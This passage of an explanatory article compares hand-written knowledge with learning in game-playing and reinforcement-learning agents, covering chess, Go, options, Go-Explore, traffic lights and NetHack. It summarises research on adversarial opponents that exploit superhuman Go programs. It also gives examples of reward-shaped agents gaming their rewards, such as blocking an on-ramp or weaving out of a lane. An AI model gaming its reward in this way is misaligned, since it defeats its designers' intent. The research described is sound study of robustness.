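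AlphaZero used none of these shortcuts, though Silver and colleagues thought some of them would probably have made it stronger. It had perfect knowledge of the rules, which let it simulate any line of play exactly, and a network structured to match the board. Its success doesn't extend to every game, since a rule-based program beat the trained agents in the dungeon game NetHack.

### Fortresses and slow attacks

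A weighted sum works well when the usual signs of advantage lead to a win. They don't in a fortress, where one side is far behind in material but has a defence that the other cannot break. An extreme example is the Penrose position, which *Diversifying AI* (2023) uses as a test. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, while White has four pawns and a king. At the usual values (nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop), Black is ahead by 29 pawns. But the queen and rooks are stuck behind Black's own pawns, and all three bishops move on squares of the same colour. White can draw by keeping the king on squares of the other colour.

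Searching deeper doesn't help much, because the material count is the same 20 moves later. Stockfish correctly evaluated one variation of this position as a draw after getting similar ones wrong, and it evaluated another as a draw even though the defender had no fortress.

Hand-written evaluation also judged slow attacks poorly. AlphaZero often gave up material early for an advantage that appeared much later. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Doggers that in most of AlphaZero's wins, Stockfish had rated its own position as fine for about 20 moves before the position collapsed.

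Learning the evaluation did not stop engines from misjudging fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leila built a fortress from a lost position against Stockfish, which had been using a neural network for years by then. Stockfish rated its position at +7 after examining 11 billion positions. Its rating stayed above +3, normally a better than 99 percent chance of winning, for over 100 moves, but the game was drawn. Stockfish's developers report that Stockfish 18 handles fortresses much better, and they credit this partly to a change in the search, which now corrects the network's scores using patterns it finds as it goes.

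### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak opponents

Programmers never found good hand-written heuristics for Go, so its strongest programs depend on learning. KataGo, which learned mainly from self-play, is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). These opponents won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they lose to amateurs. They won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders.

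KataGo's rating did not reflect this weakness, because ordinary strong opponents don't steer the game into such positions. More search made the attack less effective, but it still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

Wang and colleagues also tried a hand-written defence. Their first attack made KataGo end the game too early, so they added a rule that forbids this. The rule stopped that attack completely and hardly affected KataGo's normal strength. They then trained a new opponent against the protected version, which exploited a different weakness to win all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Similarly, fixing every known error in XCON did little about the errors nobody had seen yet.

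KataGo's developers tried a learned defence by adding positions from the attack to its training, and the new networks held up well against the original opponent. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) shows that newly trained opponents could still win. One beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91 percent of games with a new kind of attack, though this attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. Another used a version of the original attack to beat a network from May 2024 in 56 percent of games, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move.

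## Hand-chosen actions and game knowledge in reinforcement learning

AlphaZero and KataGo learned which moves to play, but the rules of chess and Go define which moves are legal. A robot has no such rules, so its developers decide which actions to allow. Developers of video-game agents often shorten the game's list of actions, and they can also give the agent a few facts about the game. Researchers have measured how much hand-chosen actions and supplied facts help since the 1990s, usually by running a learning algorithm with and without them.

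In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Q-learning, a simple and popular algorithm, keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward the agent will receive if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random in case another action is better.

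If every estimate starts at zero, the agent wanders at random until it reaches a reward. That can take a very long time if the reward is far away, so developers often add larger actions to shorten the wandering.

### Options and the four rooms

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the standard definition of a larger action, which they called an option. (This is the same Sutton who wrote *The Bitter Lesson* twenty years later.) An option has three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩:

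- I is the set of states in which the agent may start the option.
- π is the option's internal policy, which picks primitive actions while the option runs.
- β(s) is the probability that the option stops when the agent reaches state s.

An option for opening a door, for example, is available only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. A primitive action is also an option, one that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between primitive actions and longer options in the same way.

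The paper's main example is a grid of four rooms joined by four hallway cells. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It goes the intended way two-thirds of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise. Sutton and colleagues wrote eight options, two for each room. Each option takes the agent from anywhere in its room to one of the room's two exits. For each option, I contains the cells of the room and the other exit, π follows the shortest path, and β is 0 inside the room and 1 outside it.

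They first gave the agent a complete model of the grid, so that it could plan without any trial and error. The planner calculates the value V of each cell, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect from there, in repeated rounds:

V_k(s) = max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s, o, s′) V_{k−1}(s′) ]

Here r(s, o) is the expected reward while option o runs. The sum is over the cells s′ where the option might stop, and p combines the chance of stopping there with the discount for the time it takes. With primitive actions alone, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round. With the hallway options, correct values reached the neighbouring rooms after one round and the whole grid after two.

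The goal in that test was a hallway cell, where the options stop. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, no hallway option led to it, but a planner that could also use single-cell moves still did well. Its value estimates spread cell by cell for two rounds until they reached a hallway, then room by room, and were nearly right everywhere after the fourth round.

The results were similar when the agent had to learn by trial and error. Agents with options reached the goal much sooner, even on their first attempt. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent that had only the hallway options did worst in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance while moving from one hallway to another.

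An agent can also abandon an option partway through. At each step, it compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switches if that looks better. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never makes the policy worse, provided the value estimates are correct. In an example from *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs* (McGovern, Precup and colleagues, 1998), an agent crosses open ground using seven hand-placed landmarks. The trip takes 600 steps if the agent must reach each landmark before choosing another, and 474 if it may switch early. The best possible route takes 425.

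Another example is a reconnaissance plane that has to photograph sites under changing cloud cover and return before its fuel runs out. Planned as tiny movements, the problem has billions of combinations of state and action, too many for standard planning methods. With options such as "fly to this site", it has 874,800 states, which a computer of the time could solve exactly. A plane that could change course in mid-flight collected significantly more reward than one that always flew on to its chosen destination. This shows that developers can give an agent large actions without forcing it to finish them when circumstances change. However, the designers knew the weather would change, so the example doesn't test how an agent handles unforeseen conditions.

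### How much a larger action can save

Suppose a task takes ten steps and the agent has four primitive actions. The developer adds two macro-actions of five steps each. The table shows how many sequences an exhaustive search would have to cover in different cases.

| Actions available | Choices in the solution | Sequences to search |
|---|---|---|
| Four primitive actions | 10 | 4^10 = 1,048,576 |
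| Plus two macro-actions that together reach the goal | 2 | 6^2 = 36 |
| Plus two macro-actions, one of which covers half the route | 6 | 6^6 = 46,656 |
| Plus two useless macro-actions | 10 | 6^10 = 60,466,176 |
| Three primitive actions, after removing one the solution never uses | 10 | 3^10 = 59,049 |

With four basic actions and a solution ten choices long, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sequences to search. Adding the right pair of macro-actions makes the search about 29,000 times smaller, while adding a useless pair makes it 58 times larger. Even a macro-action that is useful for the task can slow down the search. With six actions, the search gets smaller only if the solution shrinks to seven choices or fewer, since 6^7 is 279,936 but 6^8 is 1,679,616. A three-step macro-action that the agent can use only once shortens the solution from ten choices to eight, so the search is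 still larger than it was without macro-actions.

Removing an action also saves a lot and is easier to get right than designing a new one, provided the solution doesn't need the removed action.

These numbers overstate the effect on a real learner. Many sequences lead to the same cell, and a learner stores what it has learned about that cell. A typical version of the four-room grid has only 104 cells, so a sensible algorithm would not need to try a million routes through it. Experiments still show that larger actions can both help and hurt.

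### Macro-actions that help and hinder

McGovern, Sutton and Fagg tested hand-chosen actions on an empty square grid in *Roles of Macro-Actions in Accelerating Reinforcement Learning* (1997). They gave the agent four extra actions that move it in a straight line until it hits a wall. They called these macro-actions, though in later terminology their stopping rule makes them options. The agent learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when the goal was at the edge of the grid, but much more slowly when the goal was in the centre.

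Both experiments used the same learning algorithm and extra actions, and only the position of the goal changed. A developer who had tested the actions on the first grid would have had no warning about the second.

McGovern and colleagues separately measured two possible causes of the speed-up, one of which was exploration. An agent that chose at random among the primitive actions visited every cell about equally often, but with the extra actions it spent most of its time along the walls. This makes it more likely to find a goal at the edge and less likely to find one in the middle. This change in exploration was too small to explain the whole speed-up.

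The other cause was the spread of value information. After an option o has run for k steps and collected a discounted reward r, the agent updates its estimate by

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γ^k max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

where α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose an option runs for five steps and ends at a goal worth 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1/8, the reward is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66, at the starting point, so the estimate there rises from 0 to 0.08 on the first success. Ordinary one-step Q-learning would have changed only the estimate for the final move. The agent would then have to return many times before the information reached a cell five steps away.

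To separate the spread of value information from exploration, the experimenters trained both update rules on the same random walk. After the agent had passed the goal three times, the ordinary rule had given only three cells a value above zero, while the rule with larger actions had already found a complete route through the upper left corner and then straight to the goal. A follow-up, *Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (1998), found the same two effects in grids and in a simulated robot, and the spread of value information again mattered more.

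McGovern and colleagues also tested grids with randomly placed obstacles, giving the agent extra actions, called macro-actions, that moved it up to five steps. These helped on average but caused trouble in just two of the grids, where the only way through was a single narrow path and the macro-actions alone couldn't bring the agent close to the goal.

### Why correct options can slow learning

*The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) shows that even well-chosen options can do harm. The experiment used a four-room grid, which seems ideal for options because anyone crossing it has to pass through the doorways. The agent had its primitive actions and four options, each of which led to one doorway by the best route from anywhere in the grid. The goal was near the corner of the last room.

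This agent learned more slowly than one with no options. The goal was at least five steps from any doorway, and before its first success the agent chose at random. The options were useful for getting to the last room, but once the agent was there, every option it chose took it back to a doorway, away from the goal. To reach the goal, it had to pick several primitive actions in a row. With four actions, the chance of choosing one particular series of five moves is (1/4)^5, or one in 1,024. With eight, it is about (1/8)^5, or one in 32,768.

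Jong and colleagues fixed this in two ways. One was to withhold the options for the first 20 attempts, by which time the agent had some idea of where the reward was. The other was to make the options available from the start everywhere except in the last room. Both agents eventually learned faster than ordinary Q-learning. The second fix requires the developer to know which room contains the goal, and that knowledge is already part of the solution.

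Other experiments by Jong and colleagues cast doubt on earlier reports of success with automatically discovered options. The programs that discovered these options often used experience replay, in which the agent stores its past experiences and learns from them again. In the experiments, an agent with both replay and options improved by the same amount as an agent with replay alone. In some of the earlier papers, the improvement attributed to options may therefore have come from replay.

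Jong and colleagues also tested a common method for making agents explore thoroughly, which is to start with value estimates that are too high. Every untried action then looks attractive until the agent tries it and lowers the estimate. With this method, options made no difference to learning speed. Even when they added an option that led straight to the goal, the agent still had to try everything else before it could conclude that this option was best.

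An agent with fewer actions learned about as fast as any in these experiments. Outside the last room it could use only the doorway options, and inside it could use only primitive actions. It therefore had to make decisions in far fewer places than the other agents, which also had to learn what to do in the middle of rooms they were only passing through. After an option it could be in one of four cells, and after a primitive action in one of 24, compared with 104 for an agent that can stop anywhere.

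These experiments are old, and their agents stored estimates in tables instead of neural networks. Later theory is more exact. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) studies tasks in which actions have predictable results and rewards are rare. "Skill" here means a reusable larger action, not a written package of instructions. The paper's mathematical analysis and experiments show that skills help less when the solutions to a task are less compressible.

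A solution is compressible if a few repeated pieces can describe it. A delivery robot's trips are compressible because many of them include "go to the lift". The combination of a safe is not, and a macro-action that enters three particular digits is useless for nearly every other safe. Compressibility explains the earlier results fairly well, since "walk to the wall" shortens the description of a route to the edge of a grid but not of a route to its centre.

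Li and colleagues also conclude that skills help exploration more than they help an agent learn from experience it already has. In the 1998 experiments, the spread of value information mattered more, but those experiments used small grids and a simple robot, where an agent could reach the goal by wandering randomly. Exploration should matter more when random wandering almost never succeeds, so the two findings may well be compatible.

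### Removing actions in video games

Developers of video-game agents have long shortened the list of actions to avoid pointless ones and simplify the programming. They mostly did this by intuition, with little research to guide them, according to *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020). In experiments with several video games, Kanervisto and colleagues found that removing actions and simplifying continuous controls can be crucial for successful learning.

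A controller with eight on-off buttons allows 2^8, or 256, combinations. Many of these are pointless, such as pressing left and right together, and a person who has played the game could probably pick out ten that are enough to play well. Without that restriction, an agent that starts by pressing buttons at random would spend most of its time on the other 246.

Continuous controls are harder still, because a mouse can turn the player's view by any angle. A developer can discretise the control into a few fixed choices, such as "turn 15 degrees left" and "turn 15 degrees right". The agent then has much less to learn, but it can no longer aim precisely at a target 7 degrees away. This might matter in a shooting game, but not in a game that only requires walking through corridors.

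Developers can also mask actions, which means blocking them only in states where they are impossible. In a strategy game, for instance, a mask can set the probability of "build a factory" to zero whenever the player has no money. A correct mask does no harm, because it blocks only actions that would have failed. Permanently removing an action is riskier, because the developer has to be right about every situation in the game. Developers face the same choice when they decide which tools to give a language model.

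### Knowledge in the reward

Larger actions can help an agent find a distant reward, and so can small rewards added along the way. *Incorporating domain knowledge into reinforcement learning* (Wu, 2026), a lecture from an MIT transportation course, gives examples of how added rewards can go wrong. An agent rewarded for high average traffic speed can learn to block the on-ramp so that no new cars join the road. A car rewarded for returning to the centre of a lane can learn to leave the centre repeatedly to collect the reward again.

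There is a safer way to add such hints. The developer writes a function Φ(s) that estimates how promising each state is, and the agent receives an extra reward for each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Say Φ is 1 at the centre of the lane and 0 at the edge, with γ = 0.99. Leaving the centre earns 0 − 1 = −1, and returning earns 0.99 − 0 = 0.99. The car loses slightly on each round trip, so the extra rewards don't encourage weaving. Extra rewards of this form don't change which policy is best, even if the developer's estimate is poor. They change only how quickly the agent finds it, and a bad estimate can slow the search. For a traffic light, Φ would naturally be higher when the queues are shorter.

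### Go-Explore and Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 Atari game in which the player explores an underground temple, collects keys and avoids traps. The player usually has to make a long series of correct moves to earn any points. The game became a standard test of exploration because agents that act at random almost never score.

*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced an algorithm that did much better. Its developers ran it both with and without knowledge of the game. The algorithm has two phases. In the first, it collects routes through the game:

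1. It groups similar situations into "cells" and records the best route it has found to each one.
2. It chooses a cell from this archive, favouring those that look promising.
3. It returns to that cell by loading a saved copy of the game.
4. It takes random actions from there, and records any new cells and any better routes to old ones.

The algorithm then goes back to step 2. Because it can return to any place it has reached, it only has to find the next short stretch by luck. In the second phase, it trains a neural network to imitate the best routes in a way that still works when the game doesn't go exactly as recorded.

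The results depend heavily on how the algorithm defines a cell. The version without game knowledge shrinks the screen to a coarse image and assigns two situations to the same cell if their images match. This works in any Atari game, but it can separate situations that differ only in the position of an enemy.

In the version with knowledge, a cell consists of the level, the room, the player's coordinates in the room and the keys the player holds. A person could name these after playing the game for ten minutes. They matter because being at a locked door with a key is very different from being there without one.

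The version without game knowledge averaged about 43,000 points, already well above earlier results. The version with game knowledge averaged 666,474, roughly 15 times as many. The confidence interval for this average is wide (461,016 to 915,557), but even its lower end is about ten times the average without the knowledge. With the knowledge, the first phase took an average of 57.6 million frames to complete the first level, or about 11 days of continuous play at the game's normal speed of 60 frames per second.

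The version with knowledge also beat agents trained on recordings of human players, which is surprising because a complete human solution contains much more information than a list of four variables. The developers believe their algorithm produced better demonstrations than the human players did.

The knowledge entered only through the definition of a cell. Nobody told the agent to fetch keys or avoid skulls, and the final network plays from the screen image alone. A mistake in the definition would have made the search less efficient but would not have forced a bad move during play. A MYCIN rule, by contrast, directly determines the advice.

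One objection to loading saved games is that an agent could simply memorise a list of button presses, because an Atari game always responds identically to the same series of actions. To rule this out, the developers tested the final networks with "sticky actions", in which the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice. If a memorised route requires 20 precisely timed changes of action, the chance of making them all on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent. To score well, a network has to respond to what is on the screen and correct for the delays. The scores above come from these tests.

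The agents were robust to unreliable timing, a disturbance the developers had chosen in advance and trained them to handle. The test did not include new rooms or changed rules, so it can't show how an agent would cope with them.

*First return, then explore* (2020) describes a later version of the algorithm. With the same kinds of knowledge, it averaged 1,731,645 points on Montezuma's Revenge, 150 times the previous best. It also explored all 255 rooms of Pitfall, another very difficult game, using only the room number and the player's coordinates. The version without game knowledge had also improved, and its first phase found routes with superhuman scores in all 55 Atari games in a standard collection. Developers no longer needed game knowledge to find superhuman routes in these games, but adding it still greatly raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge.

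### Traffic lights in Salt Lake City

Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had been testing traffic-light controllers on far too few intersections. They tested four learned controllers and two hand-written ones from an existing benchmark in simulation on 164 intersections modelled on Salt Lake City. The intersections differed in number of lanes, turning lanes, speed limits, lane lengths and traffic.

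One of the hand-written controllers was a fixed-time plan, which gives each direction a green light for a set period and then repeats the cycle. It doesn't react to traffic, but the researchers tuned its timings, which they describe as easy to do on an ordinary computer. The other, max pressure, gives the green light to the directions with the greatest "pressure", roughly the number of cars waiting to enter minus the number on the exit road. If 12 cars are waiting and 4 are on the exit road, the pressure is 8.

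In the lecture, Wu, also a researcher on the traffic-light study, lists the average delay per vehicle. A score of 1 equals the delay under an untuned fixed-time plan, and lower is better.

| Controller | Type | Relative delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | Hand-written, tuned | 0.82 |
| Max pressure | Hand-written | 0.98 |
| IDQN | Learned | 1.06 |
| MPLight | Learned | 1.11 |
| MPLight* | Learned, with extra sensor information | 1.49 |
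| IPPO | Learned | 1.69 |

All four learned controllers did worse than the untuned plan, and the tuned plan did best. If drivers waited 30 seconds on average under the untuned plan, they would wait about 25 seconds under the tuned plan and 51 under IPPO. Yet IPPO had scored 0.84 and looked like a good controller on the single intersection that earlier researchers had used, in Ingolstadt, Germany.

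Jayawardana and colleagues trained a new controller for each of the 164 intersections and tested it on that same intersection, so the results don't show how trained controllers perform on unfamiliar streets. The training methods, which researchers had developed on a few examples, often produced poor controllers elsewhere.

The fixed-time plan had been tuned, and more tuning of the learning algorithms might have narrowed the gap. A fixed-time plan would also do badly if an accident blocked one of the roads, since it would keep giving green lights to an empty lane. The researchers warn against using their results as evidence against reinforcement learning for traffic lights. The results do show that success at one intersection is weak evidence of success at 163 more.

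Jayawardana and colleagues found similar problems in simpler tasks, such as Cartpole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Cartpole is one of the easiest tests in the field, and four popular algorithms all get a perfect score on the standard version. The researchers created 576 versions with different masses, pole lengths, forces and gravity. The best algorithm fully solved only 61 percent of them, and all four struggled with about 17 percent.

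Some of the trouble may come from knowledge that people built in. In another standard task, the agent must swing a pendulum upright, and the reward includes a penalty for using force. The researchers suggest that designers chose the size of this penalty to suit the usual pendulum. A heavier one needs more force, so the same penalty could discourage the agent from ever swinging it up. They did not test this hypothesis separately, but it is a plausible example of a hand-chosen number that works only in the conditions its designers had in mind.

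### Learning a correction to a hand-written rule

Wu counts about ten unsuccessful applications of reinforcement learning in the first two years at MIT, and recommends against making agents learn things that people already know. One alternative is residual policy learning. A hand-written rule proposes an action, a neural network proposes a correction, and the agent executes the sum:

action = rule(s) + correction(s)

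Suppose a car-following rule gives an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, but the light ahead is about to turn red. The network might add −0.7, so that the car brakes gently at 0.2. Where the network has learned nothing useful and its output is close to zero, the car follows the rule, so training starts from reasonable driving instead of random behaviour. The network can still learn a harmful correction, so the rule does not guarantee safety.

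Because a single rule rarely suits every road, Wu and colleagues have extended the method to combine several rules, including constant acceleration, constant braking and a standard model of how drivers follow the car ahead. The network also receives a description of the road and traffic so that it can adapt its corrections. They used residual policy learning to study eco-driving, in which cars adjust their speed near traffic lights to save fuel, across more than a million simulated scenarios. They estimate that eco-driving could cut carbon dioxide emissions at intersections by 11 to 22 percent. This estimate covers the overall benefit of eco-driving and does not show how much the hand-written rules contributed.

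The hand-written part of a system can also make the final decision. In an automated warehouse, robots have to cross the floor without blocking one another. A conventional planner can work out their paths one at a time, but the result depends heavily on the order in which it plans them. Wu and colleagues trained a network to choose this order and left the path planning to the conventional planner. The warehouse's throughput rose by 20 percent.

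## NetHack: a rule-based program against trained agents

Go-Explore could practise in the same rooms repeatedly because Montezuma's Revenge never changes. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, creates a new dungeon for every game. The player has to descend about 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back out, which players call ascending. Death is permanent, so a player who dies has to start again at the top of a different dungeon.

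NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, and they interact in odd ways. PC Gamer's *Nearly 40 years after launch, NetHack just got a 5.0.0 release* quotes one rule from the latest version: "pets avoid eating shapeshifter corpses unless starving or nearly feral." The player sees only one level at a time, and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of key presses. Most people learn the game with the help of long guides by other players, so anyone writing a NetHack program has plenty of domain knowledge to draw on.

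NetHack is a good but limited test of robustness. An agent can't memorise a route, and one bad decision can end a game that was going well. But the rules stay the same from game to game, so a programmer can prepare for every kind of monster without knowing where it will appear.

### The 2021 challenge

In 2021 researchers at Facebook AI Research and their partners ran a NetHack competition for the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Teams could write rules by hand, train a neural network or do both. There were prizes for the best agent overall, the best that relied on a neural network, the best without one (a "symbolic" agent), and the best from an academic or independent team. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports 483 registered entrants and 631 submissions.

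The top 15 entrants in each track qualified for the final test, where they could each enter three agents, and every agent played 4,096 games. The organisers ranked agents by number of wins, then by median game score, then by mean score. They also varied the starting character, from strong fighters such as the Valkyrie to weak ones such as the Tourist, so an agent needed to play many kinds of character decently to get a good median score.

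No agent won any of the more than half a million games, so the median score decided the ranking. Symbolic agents took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural track. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap between symbolic and neural agents at more than four times. RAPH was a hybrid that used a neural network for fighting and hand-written rules for nearly everything else, and agents with less hand-written code did worse. This probably explains why the two figures differ.

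NetHack Challenge (2021), the organisers' post on the results, reports that both winning symbolic teams had intended to enter the neural track but switched because their hand-written methods "scaled much better". This makes the result more convincing, since these teams often had a lot of machine learning experience and had no obvious reason to prefer rules. The neural teams also had two ready-made agents to build on, while the symbolic teams wrote many thousands of lines of code from scratch. However, the contest lasted less than five months, and Sutton concedes in his essay that built-in knowledge helps in the short term.

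### How AutoAscend chooses an action

AutoAscend keeps a detailed record of the game, including the levels it has visited, the items it has seen and how old each corpse is. It chooses actions using strategies, hand-written routines for goals such as exploring a level. Piterbarg and colleagues count eleven main strategies in its code, and these share smaller routines. At every step, a central controller checks a set of conditions to decide which strategy to run.

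The table shows some of the situations AutoAscend's developers prepared for.

| Situation | What the program does | Knowledge behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing urgent | Explores and collects items | How to disarm traps and identify items, for instance from shop prices |
| A monster appears | Fights | Damage formulas from the game's code, and which monsters are dangerous to hit |
| Health is very low | Heals | When to use potions, spells or prayer |
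| The character is hungry | Eats | Which corpses are safe, and for how long |
| The character falls into a bank vault | Drops its gold and follows the guard out | What the guard wants |

If a jackal appears three squares east of a Samurai exploring a corridor, the controller interrupts exploration and switches to the combat strategy. NetHack accepts 113 key presses, but the developers reduced combat to 34 actions. The character can move, strike, throw or shoot something, or zap a wand, each in any of eight directions. It can also wait or write "Elbereth" on the floor, which frightens many monsters away.

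AutoAscend scores each of the 34 actions and chooses the highest. If, for illustration, throwing a dagger east scored 14, waiting 9 and stepping forward 6, the Samurai would throw the dagger. Throwing takes three key presses, to throw, select the dagger and give the direction, but AutoAscend handles them as a single action. If the Samurai's dog were in the way, another rule would prevent the throw.

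If more jackals arrive and the Samurai is close to death, emergency healing interrupts the fight. If the Samurai wins, the food rules apply. AutoAscend eats fresh, safe corpses until the character is full. If there are none, it waits until the character is hungry before eating its rations. As a last resort it prays, but only if the character is fainting from hunger and hasn't prayed in the last 500 turns. The developers report that these food rules improved the program significantly, especially for characters who fight badly.

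These strategies resemble the options of reinforcement learning, except that people wrote both the routines and the rule for switching between them. In RAPH, a trained network chose among 19 fighting actions when a monster came close, and hand-written routines controlled the agent at other times. AutoAscend's developers also thought a trained network might improve on their combat scores. RAPH's lower score doesn't show that they were wrong, because the two programs differed in many other ways.

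### Training networks on AutoAscend's games

Stockfish's first neural network learned from the engine's hand-written evaluation and then surpassed it. Piterbarg and colleagues tried a similar approach in NetHack, training neural networks on AutoAscend's play. They added about a dozen lines to AutoAscend's code to record which strategy chose each action, then had it play almost 110,000 games. This produced more than three billion examples, each containing a game screen, the key AutoAscend pressed and the strategy that chose it.

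They first trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads the game step by step and keeps a running memory, to predict AutoAscend's next key press. They then used the strategy labels to train a second version that predicted AutoAscend's current strategy and let a smaller network for that strategy choose the key. To check that the second version wasn't better just because it was bigger, they also enlarged the first without giving it the labels, which didn't improve its performance.

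They repeated the comparison with a larger design that added a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Finally, they trained the networks further with reinforcement learning in the game.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Mean dungeon level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 658 | 403 | 1.11 |
| LSTM with strategy labels | 931 | 614 | 1.09 |
| Transformer and LSTM | 1,318 | 914 | 1.36 |
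| Transformer and LSTM with strategy labels | 1,151 | 731 | 1.26 |
| LSTM with strategy labels and reinforcement learning | 1,551 | 972 | 1.09 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 4,918 | 3.10 |

Both networks learned from the same recorded games, but the hand-made labels raised the LSTM's mean score by about 40 percent and lowered the larger network's by 13 percent. Piterbarg and colleagues' explanation is that the LSTM had not learned all it could from the games, so the extra structure helped, whereas the larger network was already fitting them too closely, and the labels made it worse at new games.

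The best network still scored less than a fifth of AutoAscend's mean. More data would not have closed the gap, because the benefit of extra games shrank quickly and scores levelled off at around 1,000. Doubling the number of transformer layers made the results worse. Each network trained for only 48 hours on one graphics processor, which is very little by current standards, but performance had stopped improving by then.

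One likely reason for the gap is that AutoAscend's choices depend on information that isn't on the screen. For example, it may pray if the character last prayed 600 turns ago but not if the last prayer was 100 turns ago, even when the two screens look identical. AutoAscend stores the turn number of the last prayer. A network has to learn from examples that the last prayer matters, and then remember when it happened for hundreds of steps. Hambro and colleagues also list handling long-term relationships in the game among the main advantages of symbolic agents.

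### Deaths and scores

AutoAscend was the best program in the contest, but it did not play NetHack well. Its median score was a little above what the game's community considers a beginner's score. It did much better with strong characters. About one in 20 of its Valkyries scored over 30,000 points, and about as many reached dungeon level 10. Winning human games average 6.98 million points.

Many of the finalists' characters died while faint from hunger or while praying. Some of this hunger was a side effect of the scoring. Several teams kept their characters on the upper levels, where monsters are weaker, and collected points by killing the monsters that appeared. This protects a weak character such as a Tourist, but food eventually runs out on levels already explored. AutoAscend's prayer rule is also risky, since it waits until the character is fainting and can't defend itself.

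Game score is a poor measure of progress towards winning. An agent can raise its score by staying near the entrance, while some expert players try to win with as few points as possible. Among the networks trained on AutoAscend's games, the one with the highest score reached an average level of 1.09, while one with a lower score reached 1.36. The symbolic agents' lead is in collecting points early in the game.

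The contest didn't test what happens when the game's rules change, which can cause more trouble for a hand-written program than a new dungeon does. Earlier NetHack programs often relied on bugs that the game's developers later fixed. The contest used version 3.6.6, and the new version contains more than 3,100 fixes and changes, according to *NetHack 5.0.0 released* (2026). Someone would have to check AutoAscend's rules against all of these, much as DEC's staff had to keep XCON's rules up to date.

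### Language models in the dungeon

Language models have a lot of knowledge about NetHack before they play it because their training data includes text about the game. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes NetPlay, an early attempt to use this knowledge. The agent ran on GPT-4 and was inspired by AutoAscend.

*BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on several games, found that GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, even though it correctly said that rotten food was very dangerous when asked. AutoAscend's food rules contain the same fact, but the program checks them every time it eats.

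BALROG measures progress instead of points. It takes the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level an agent reaches, and uses human games to estimate how often a player who gets that far goes on to win. A new game counts as 0 percent and a win as 100. A result of 2 percent means about one in 50 human games that reached that stage ended in a win, not that the agent completed 2 percent of the dungeon. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* reports that the best model in the first tests, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57 percent over five games.

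Results have since improved a great deal. In January 2026, Kenny published Glyphbox, a NetHack harness that gives the model ready-made commands for finding paths and exploring (*Vaguely Aligned*). The best of its 37 games with GPT-5.2 reached 12.56 percent, according to *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The best published game on BALROG's own leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.61 percent without any tools.

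Fox and colleagues built a harness with no NetHack-specific knowledge. It writes everything that happens to a log file, which the model can search with code. With GPT-5.6, its best first game reached 25.66 percent. This shows that a current model can get further with general tools than an older model did with Glyphbox's hand-written NetHack commands. Because the models differ, the results don't prove that a general harness is better than one made for NetHack.

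Their highest figure, 40.8 percent, calls for more caution because the agent played the same dungeon five times and kept its log between games, so it could look up what had killed it before. This is a good test of learning from experience but a weaker one of coping with an unfamiliar dungeon. These results also come from the best games. A typical game goes much worse, and even the best ended well short of a win.

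### Hand-written routines for language models

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on hand-chosen actions in NetHack. It tested 14 language models with and without 78 hand-written Python routines, such as "explore", "fight" and "leave the shop". All the agents had the same software for remembering the map and tracking items, so only the available actions differed.

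| Average over 14 models | Primitive actions only | Both | Routines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Game score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

The routines nearly tripled progress and cut the cost by 86 percent, because one decision by the model could cover many key presses. The averages are low partly because many of the models were small. GPT-5, the strongest model, reached dungeon level 4 in 84 percent of its games with the routines and in 3 percent without them.

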